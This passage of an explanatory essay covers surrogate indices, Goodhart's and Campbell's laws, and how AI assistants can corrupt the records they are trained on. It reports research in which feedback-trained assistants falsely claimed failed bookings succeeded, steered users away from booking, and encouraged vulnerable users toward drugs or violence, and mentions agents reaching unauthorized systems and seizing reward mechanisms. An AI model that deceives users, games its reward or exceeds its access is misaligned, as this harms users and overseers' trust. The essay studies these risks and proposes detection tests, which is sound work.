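*γ*₁ × (effect on *S*₁) + *γ*₂ × (effect on *S*₂)

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. If older records show that the chance of finishing high school is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading, the predicted effect on that chance is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5, or 3 percentage points.

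Two of the method's three assumptions are that the treatment and control groups are comparable, which random assignment achieves, and that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the older records as in the trial. A World Bank blog post illustrates the risk in the second assumption with a job-training trial in Guatemala whose long-term effects researchers predict from Mexican social security data.

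The third assumption, surrogacy, is usually the hardest to defend. It requires that once researchers know someone's early measures and background, knowing whether she received the treatment would not improve their prediction of her late outcome. Surrogacy fails if the treatment also affects the outcome through something the early measures don't capture. Even if it doesn't, surrogacy can fail if a hidden trait affects both the early measures and the outcome. Keen students, for example, may do more homework and also do better in exams for other reasons. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to address this second problem.

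Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a program that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside, random assignment put 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set those late results aside and tried to estimate them from Riverside's early results, using data on 13,725 people in three other places as the older records.

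| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The program's effect was large at first and then shrank, so assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would continue would have led to an estimate nearly twice the true effect. With a year and a half of data, the index came close to the true effect because it was based on how much early employment usually lasted for people in the other places. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the nine-year estimate, because a prediction leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the program.

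However, the index was badly wrong when it used only one quarter of data, and researchers needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. Evaluators of a similar job-training program could then use six quarters of data with more confidence.

### How an assistant breaks the prediction

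GAIN's early measures were hard to fake, because a person had to have a job to count as employed. Homework marks are easier to fake. Suppose that before chatbots existed, students who scored 10 points higher on homework later scored 4 points higher on a supervised exam. If a trial now gives some students an assistant and their homework marks rise by 10 points, the index predicts a 4-point gain on the exam, but the true gain is zero if the assistant wrote the extra work.

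Surrogacy fails here because knowing who had the assistant improves the prediction of exam scores, even among students with the same homework mark. If two students both score 80 for homework, but one worked alone and the other would have scored 70 without the assistant, the second student's expected exam score is 4 points lower. In the formula *R* = *a* + *bY* + *dT* + *e*, the whole rise in homework marks is *d*, and the index turns it into a forecast of learning. In the Chinese schools, where homework scores rose and exam scores fell, the forecast would have had the wrong sign.

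Adding a better measure reduces the error but may not remove it. Suppose that when the older records include both homework and a supervised quiz, each homework point predicts 0.1 exam points and each quiz point predicts 0.5. AI-written homework raises the homework score by 10 points and leaves the quiz score unchanged, so the forecast gain falls from 4 exam points to 1. Dropping homework from the index would reduce the forecast gain to zero. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait advertisements, which attract clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to an index based on clicks would probably reduce the error.

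The older records can also go out of date. If students in the control group use a chatbot at home, their homework no longer predicts exam scores as it did before 2022. Course grades have the same problem when grade inflation makes an A easier to get.

Researchers can't detect these failures from the data available at the time, because the trial has no exam results yet and the older records don't include the assistant. They can still allow for some error. If they assume that having the assistant changes the expected exam score of students with the same homework mark by at most 4 points, a forecast gain of 4 points means a true gain between 0 and 8. Athey and colleagues derive such bounds and show that, without an assumption like this, any effect on an outcome with no upper or lower limit is consistent with the data. A small supervised test would narrow the range more convincingly than an assumed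 limit.

### Effects that fade and return

Measuring later does not always give a better forecast. Project STAR, an experiment that began in Tennessee in 1985, randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classrooms between kindergarten and third grade. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues linked these pupils to tax records in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (2011).

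Pupils in better classes, judged by their classmates' end-of-year scores, did better on tests at first. This advantage faded from test scores in later grades, but those pupils earned more at 27. Pupils whose kindergarten teacher had more than ten years of experience also earned $1,093 a year more at that age than pupils with less experienced teachers. Small classes raised college attendance at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points, but their estimated effect on earnings at 27 was imprecise and not statistically significant.

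One explanation is that good classes also taught habits such as effort and self-control, since gains in these persisted after the test-score gains faded. Later test scores were closer in time to the earnings, but an index built only from them would have missed much of the benefit. The earlier scores would have been a better surrogate.

An AI tutor whose effect on test scores disappears within a year might therefore still have done some good, though the STAR results are no reason to expect it. STAR pupils spent a year with a teacher and classmates, while a student who hands in AI-written homework may have gained no habit that could show up later. Long-term effects can also take decades to measure. The STAR pupils turned 27 about 22 years after the experiment began, and the study of their earnings appeared four years after that.

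### Waiting or acting early

Online platforms run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The participants largely agreed that early and late effects seldom point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

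The exceptions include changes to the quality of what people see. When Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first searched more to complete the same task, then gradually came back less often.

These exceptions are worrying for assistants, whose value depends mainly on the quality of their answers. Sigerson and colleagues note only that chatbots may pose a similar problem. The reassuring results also concern decisions that serve the platform and are measured by activity or revenue. Two months is a short time to find out whether advice was good.

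Whether an early result is good enough also depends on the decision. GAIN's early results had the right sign throughout, which was enough to tell whether the program raised employment, but they would have misled a county that needed a gain of at least 8 points to cover its costs. Early measures can also be a poor basis for choosing between options. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), decisions based directly on one to six months of revenue did no detectably better than the status quo, although after the first month a surrogate index accurately estimated effects on 18-month revenue.

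The value of waiting depends heavily on whether a decision can be reversed. Suppose a school district thinks an assistant has an 80% chance of raising exam scores by 2 points a year and a 20% chance of lowering them by 3, and that one year of use in a few trial schools will show which is true. Over five years, the expected gains per pupil are:

| Choice | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Sign a five-year contract now | 5 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3) = 5.0 |
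| Wait a year, then adopt it only if it helps | 4 × 0.8 × 2 = 6.4 |
| Adopt it now, then drop it if it harms | 1.0 + 6.4 = 7.4 |

Acting early is the best option here if the district can later stop using the assistant; otherwise it is the worst. The district must also keep a comparison group, for example by introducing the assistant in a random half of its schools first.

Acting on an early record is reasonable when the assistant can't produce that record itself, past studies link it to the late outcome, and any harm would be small and easy to undo. For example, supervised quiz results might justify using a revision assistant for a term. Waiting makes more sense when the only early evidence is AI-written work, or when a mistake could be irreversible, as with an assistant that tells patients whether they need emergency care. Researchers can then continue a limited, closely monitored trial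 until they have enough late outcomes.

Delay is a particular problem with AI because the developer may replace the model before the records arrive. Researchers can still use the old model's records to check which early measures predicted the later results, then use those measures to evaluate the new model. They need to repeat the check if the new model can do something the old one could not, such as complete the quiz that served as the early measure.

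## What happens when records become a target

A developer who knows that a supervised quiz predicts later exam results can use the quiz to check whether an assistant works, but can also train the assistant to raise quiz scores. The quiz may then stop being good evidence, because the training favours anything that raises the scores, whether or not it improves exam results.

Suppose a school district compares exam marks in schools with and without a tutoring assistant, only to find out whether the assistant helps. This is evaluation, and the marks have no effect on the assistant. The marks become a target if the developer trains the assistant to raise them, if the district buys whichever assistant raises them most, or if it pays the developer for each extra point. An evaluator wants to know *bt*, the part of the rise in marks that comes from students' real gains. A reward based on marks counts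 *bt* and *d*, the part the assistant adds directly, equally, so it encourages raising whichever is easier to increase.

Selection can favour *d* even if nobody tries to influence the record. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a tutor and keeps the one whose students get the best homework marks. Marks differ between versions because some teach more (a standard deviation of 1 point) and some do more of the homework for the student (3 points). If the two effects are independent and normally distributed, the marks have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16 points. The best of 20 versions will typically be 1.87 standard deviations, or 5.9 points, above average. Only a tenth of that lead, 1²/(1² + 3²), or about 0.6 points, will typically come from better teaching.

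### Two laws and a model of pay

Social scientists described this problem long before chatbots. The online note *Campbell's Law* summarizes a law named after the psychologist Donald Campbell. The more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. For example, police under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes could corrupt the figure by not recording complaints they don't expect to solve. They could also distort justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence if he confesses to old burglaries, including some he didn't commit.

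Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but if a developer trained an assistant to raise homework marks, the link between those marks and exam results could break in the same way. Campbell's law holds that using a measure to make decisions also tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor. In this case, teachers who rely on homework to find struggling students would miss some of them.

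A reward can do damage even when everyone is honest and the measure is accurate, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show. In their model, an employer hires a worker for several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort *t* to put into each, at a personal cost *C*(*t*), and the employer gains *B*(*t*). The employer sees only some measures of the work, which average *μ*(*t*) but include random error, and pays *α* for each unit of them plus a fixed wage *β*. With a single measure, the value of the job to the worker is

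*αμ*(*t*) + *β* − *C*(*t*) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

The last term is the cost of uncertain pay to a worker who dislikes risk, where *r* is how strongly the worker dislikes it and *σ*² is the variance of the error. The expression does not include the employer's gain *B*(*t*). If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a tutor willingly works 8 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between drilling exam questions and explaining ideas. Her pupils need both, and the amount they learn is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. If she spends 4 hours on each, they learn 4 units. If the school instead pays her for exam scores, which are proportional to hours of drill alone, she may work 10 hours and spend them all on drill. Scores then rise by 150% and learning falls to zero.

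Real exams reward some understanding, so the damage would usually be smaller. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer has a good objective measure. They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could apply this by using test scores to train a vocabulary drill but not a general tutor.

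### Teachers who changed the answers

Critics of high-stakes tests had long warned that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out. University of Chicago economist Steven Levitt says in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* that neither side of the debate had raised the possibility of outright cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago pupils' answers to every question on a standardized test, in more than 35,000 classrooms between 1993 and 1999.

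They looked for two signs. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. If *g* is the class's rank among all classes by score gain, from 0 to 1, the measure is

*g*(this year)² + (1 − *g*(next year))²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81, while one that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.50 scores 1.15. The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

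Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classrooms had both than chance would produce. *Rotten Apples* (2002), an earlier version of their paper, gives a simplified formula. If 5% of 1,000 honest classrooms have large swings in scores, 5% have suspicious answers, and the two are unrelated, then 2.5 classrooms should have both (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If 12 classrooms have both, cheating probably explains nine or ten of them. Using this approach, Jacob and Levitt estimated that a teacher or administrator had cheated on at least one test in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year.

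The school system then let Jacob and Levitt check with a retest. They chose roughly 120 classrooms to take a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). Specially trained staff from the central office gave the retest and guarded the answer sheets. The table shows average reading gains since the previous spring, in the test's own units.

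| Classrooms | Gain on first test | Gain on retest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | −8.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 | −2.3 |

The third row makes this strong evidence, because if large gains were mostly luck, they should have shrunk on the retest whether or not the answers looked suspicious. The contrast was smaller in mathematics, where scores dropped 10.7 points in the first group and 3.3 in the third.

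Cheating also increased when the stakes rose. From 1996 the school system put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it began holding back low-scoring pupils in some grades. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by 0.43 and about 0.65 percentage points respectively, which is large compared with the overall rate of 1.1%. Classrooms with average or better pupils showed no increase.

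Even so, the record still had some value. The Chicago Reporter, citing an earlier draft of the research, reported that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the city's gains in test scores. Legal ways of raising scores may matter more than cheating. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt cite studies in which much of the gain from high-stakes testing did not carry over to other tests that seemed to measure the same skills.

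### When training creates the same incentive

An assistant has no job to lose, but training can still favour replies that influence its own measure. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such incentives in a causal diagram that marks the system's decision and its reward. Let *D* be the assistant's reply, *Y* what the student learns, *W* the homework she hands in, *R* her mark and *U* the reward in training. Two paths lead from the reply to the reward:

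*D* → *Y* → *R* → *U*

*D* → *W* → *R* → *U*

Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable, such as *W*, roughly to mean that the expected reward would change if the reply's effect on that variable changed and its other effects stayed the same. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. The homework diagram therefore allows incentives both to teach and to write the homework. If the school uses the marks only for evaluation, there is no arrow from *R* to *U* and the marks create neither incentive.

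A developer could remove the diagram's second path by replacing homework with a supervised exam, because nothing the assistant writes would reach the examiner. But each of the four ways to change the record without changing the real result, such as persuading the record-keeper or choosing which events enter the record, can add another path. In 2026, AI agents reached computer systems they were not authorized to use, so researchers must check, rather than assume, that an assistant is separate from its record. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave an agent that takes direct control of its own reward mechanism as an example of what designers may want to prevent.

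The theorem shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and it depends on someone drawing the right arrows in the diagram. A developer who doesn't know that teachers let the assistant suggest marks will leave out the most important path, from the assistant's suggestions to the marks.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may learn to change a user's opinions, because users with stronger feelings could be easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with her original opinions. Changing her opinions then earns the system no extra reward, as long as the change doesn't affect the prediction.

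### Assistants trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user approval is the measure an assistant is trained on. They started with small language models that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give feedback. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant towards replies that had received a thumbs-up and away from those that had received a thumbs-down.

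In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor feedback when they heard about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In another setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs or violence as if with a therapist. When only 2% of them would reward encouragement to give in, the assistant learned to recognize those users from their backgrounds and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Averages can miss this kind of harm. If an assistant helps 98% of its users by 1 point and harms the other 2% by 10 points, the average is still a gain of 0.78 points (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10).

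The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on standard safety tests but otherwise had little effect, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking.

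Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, and they admit that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic. The largest model they used had 27 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so we can't infer from the experiments how often commercial assistants behave this way today. Still, the experiments show that ordinary training on ratings can produce unintended deception and that standard tests can miss it.

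### Training on outcomes

Developers and researchers are also interested in rewards based on what happens after a reply. Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight is one example, and *RLNVR* (2025) concerns training on unverified real-world rewards. Real outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so some projects train on predicted ones. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes AI research experiments and another predicts the gain from each. The prediction is used as the reward, so evaluating a proposal takes one call to a language model instead of a full training run.

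The predictions draw on records of real experiments, which should make them more reliable. But during training, the researchers also add new proposals to the pool of past results, with predicted gains instead of measured ones. If the predictor overrates one kind of proposal, training will favour that kind, and the added results will repeat the error.

A developer who trained an assistant on a surrogate index would face the same problem. The index might predict exam results well for ordinary students, but training would favor any reply that raises the index, including replies that don't improve exam results. The developer could detect this by checking some predictions against real exam results during training, but would have to wait for those results.

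### Tests for influence

Five tests can show whether an assistant has moved a record without changing the real result.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare supervised and unsupervised parts of a record | Work the assistant did for the user | Narrow preparation for the supervised part |
| Re-score a random sample blind | Favouritism, persuasion and altered entries | Evidence that the assistant wrote |
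| Check a record the assistant should not affect | Existing differences between groups, or a general change in record-keeping | Influence on the target record alone |
| Compare records from two keepers | A change in only one record | An error that reached both |
| Keep one record out of training | Gains limited to the record used in training | Weaknesses that both records share |

The first test needs a comparison group, because supervision can change results for other reasons. In Chicago, even randomly chosen classrooms lost 2.3 points on the retest. Suppose that in a trial of an assistant, students who use it average 85 on homework and 60 on a supervised test, while other students average 75 and 65. The users score 25 points lower on the test than on homework, and the other students score 10 points lower. If both tasks depend equally on real skill, the assistant added 15 points more to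 homework than to the test. When separate marks for homework and tests are unavailable, researchers can compare courses with more and less homework, as Chirikov did.

Blind re-scoring needs only a small sample if altered entries are common. If an assistant has altered 5% of entries, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). To recognize the alteration, someone then has to check the entry against the original exam paper or recording.

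The third test might use history marks in a trial of a mathematics tutor. If the tutor's users gain 6 points in mathematics and 5 in history, their teachers may be marking them more generously in every subject. But the tutor may also have helped students finish their mathematics sooner, leaving them more time for history, so researchers should choose a record that the assistant is unlikely to improve even indirectly.

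Two records are most useful together when their keepers rely on different evidence. Transfusion records helped show whether rising coding intensity reflected sicker patients, because a hospital can add a diagnosis code much more easily than it can add a transfusion. An insurer's record of the diagnosis would have added little, because it came from the hospital.

Keeping a record out of training prevents it from becoming a target only if developers also avoid using it to choose which versions of the assistant to keep. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on one exam board's questions and holds back another's. After the first round of training, students who use the assistant gain 2 points on both exams. After the fifth, they gain 9 points on the first exam and 3 on the second, which suggests that most of the later gains are specific to the first exam. If the developer then keeps only the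 versions that do well on the second exam, that exam becomes a target too.

Researchers can find out how much tampering a detection method misses by planting known cases in the data. Jacob and Levitt did this by changing pupils' test answers. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, their method caught the change only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught the change just under 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced similarly large gains. If such a method found nothing, that would therefore be good evidence against gross tampering but almost none against small changes.

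### The case for training on records anyway

The main alternative to training assistants on records is training them on users' approval, which may be even easier to influence. An assistant can get a better rating just by persuading the person it is already talking to, whereas a student's exam result depends on an examiner the assistant never meets.

This argument works for the failed bookings. Suppose 100 users ask for a ticket, the booking tool fails for 10 of them, and users approve unless they hear about an error.

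| When the tool fails, the assistant | Users who approve | Tickets per 100 people who asked | Tickets per 100 requests still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the error | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Claims success | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Talks the user out of the trip | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Training on approval rewards both kinds of deception, while training on the airline's count of tickets, divided by the number of users who asked, rewards neither. But if the company excludes withdrawn requests from the denominator, the assistant can get a perfect score by discouraging the 10 users it failed. The airline's record is accurate either way, and only the company's choice of which users to count has changed.

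The argument is much weaker for records built from text. An assistant can raise a homework mark or a billing code without deceiving anyone, by writing the text that the record-keeper reads. If a student knows she didn't write her essay, her own account of what she learned might even be more accurate than the mark.

Corrupting a record can also do more damage than corrupting a rating. A false five-star rating mainly misleads the developer and future buyers, but a false diagnosis can mislead the patient's next doctor, and an undeserved grade can take a university place from another student. Training on records neglects benefits that the records leave out, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, whereas a user's rating might reflect them.

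Training on records is therefore easiest to defend when the record is based on evidence the assistant can't produce, counts everyone who asked for help, and covers most of what users need. A supervised exam could meet these conditions for a tool that teaches a fixed syllabus, but few records would meet them for a general-purpose assistant. Its developer could give a record a small weight in training alongside other feedback, and use a separate record to check the result.

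Researchers could also test the argument directly by training separate copies of one model on approval, on a record and on both, randomly assigning people to the copies, and comparing the groups on a supervised outcome that none of the training used. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues comes close to this test, and buyers in it did better with the assistant trained on outcomes. But those outcomes were simulated, and the assistant could not change them.
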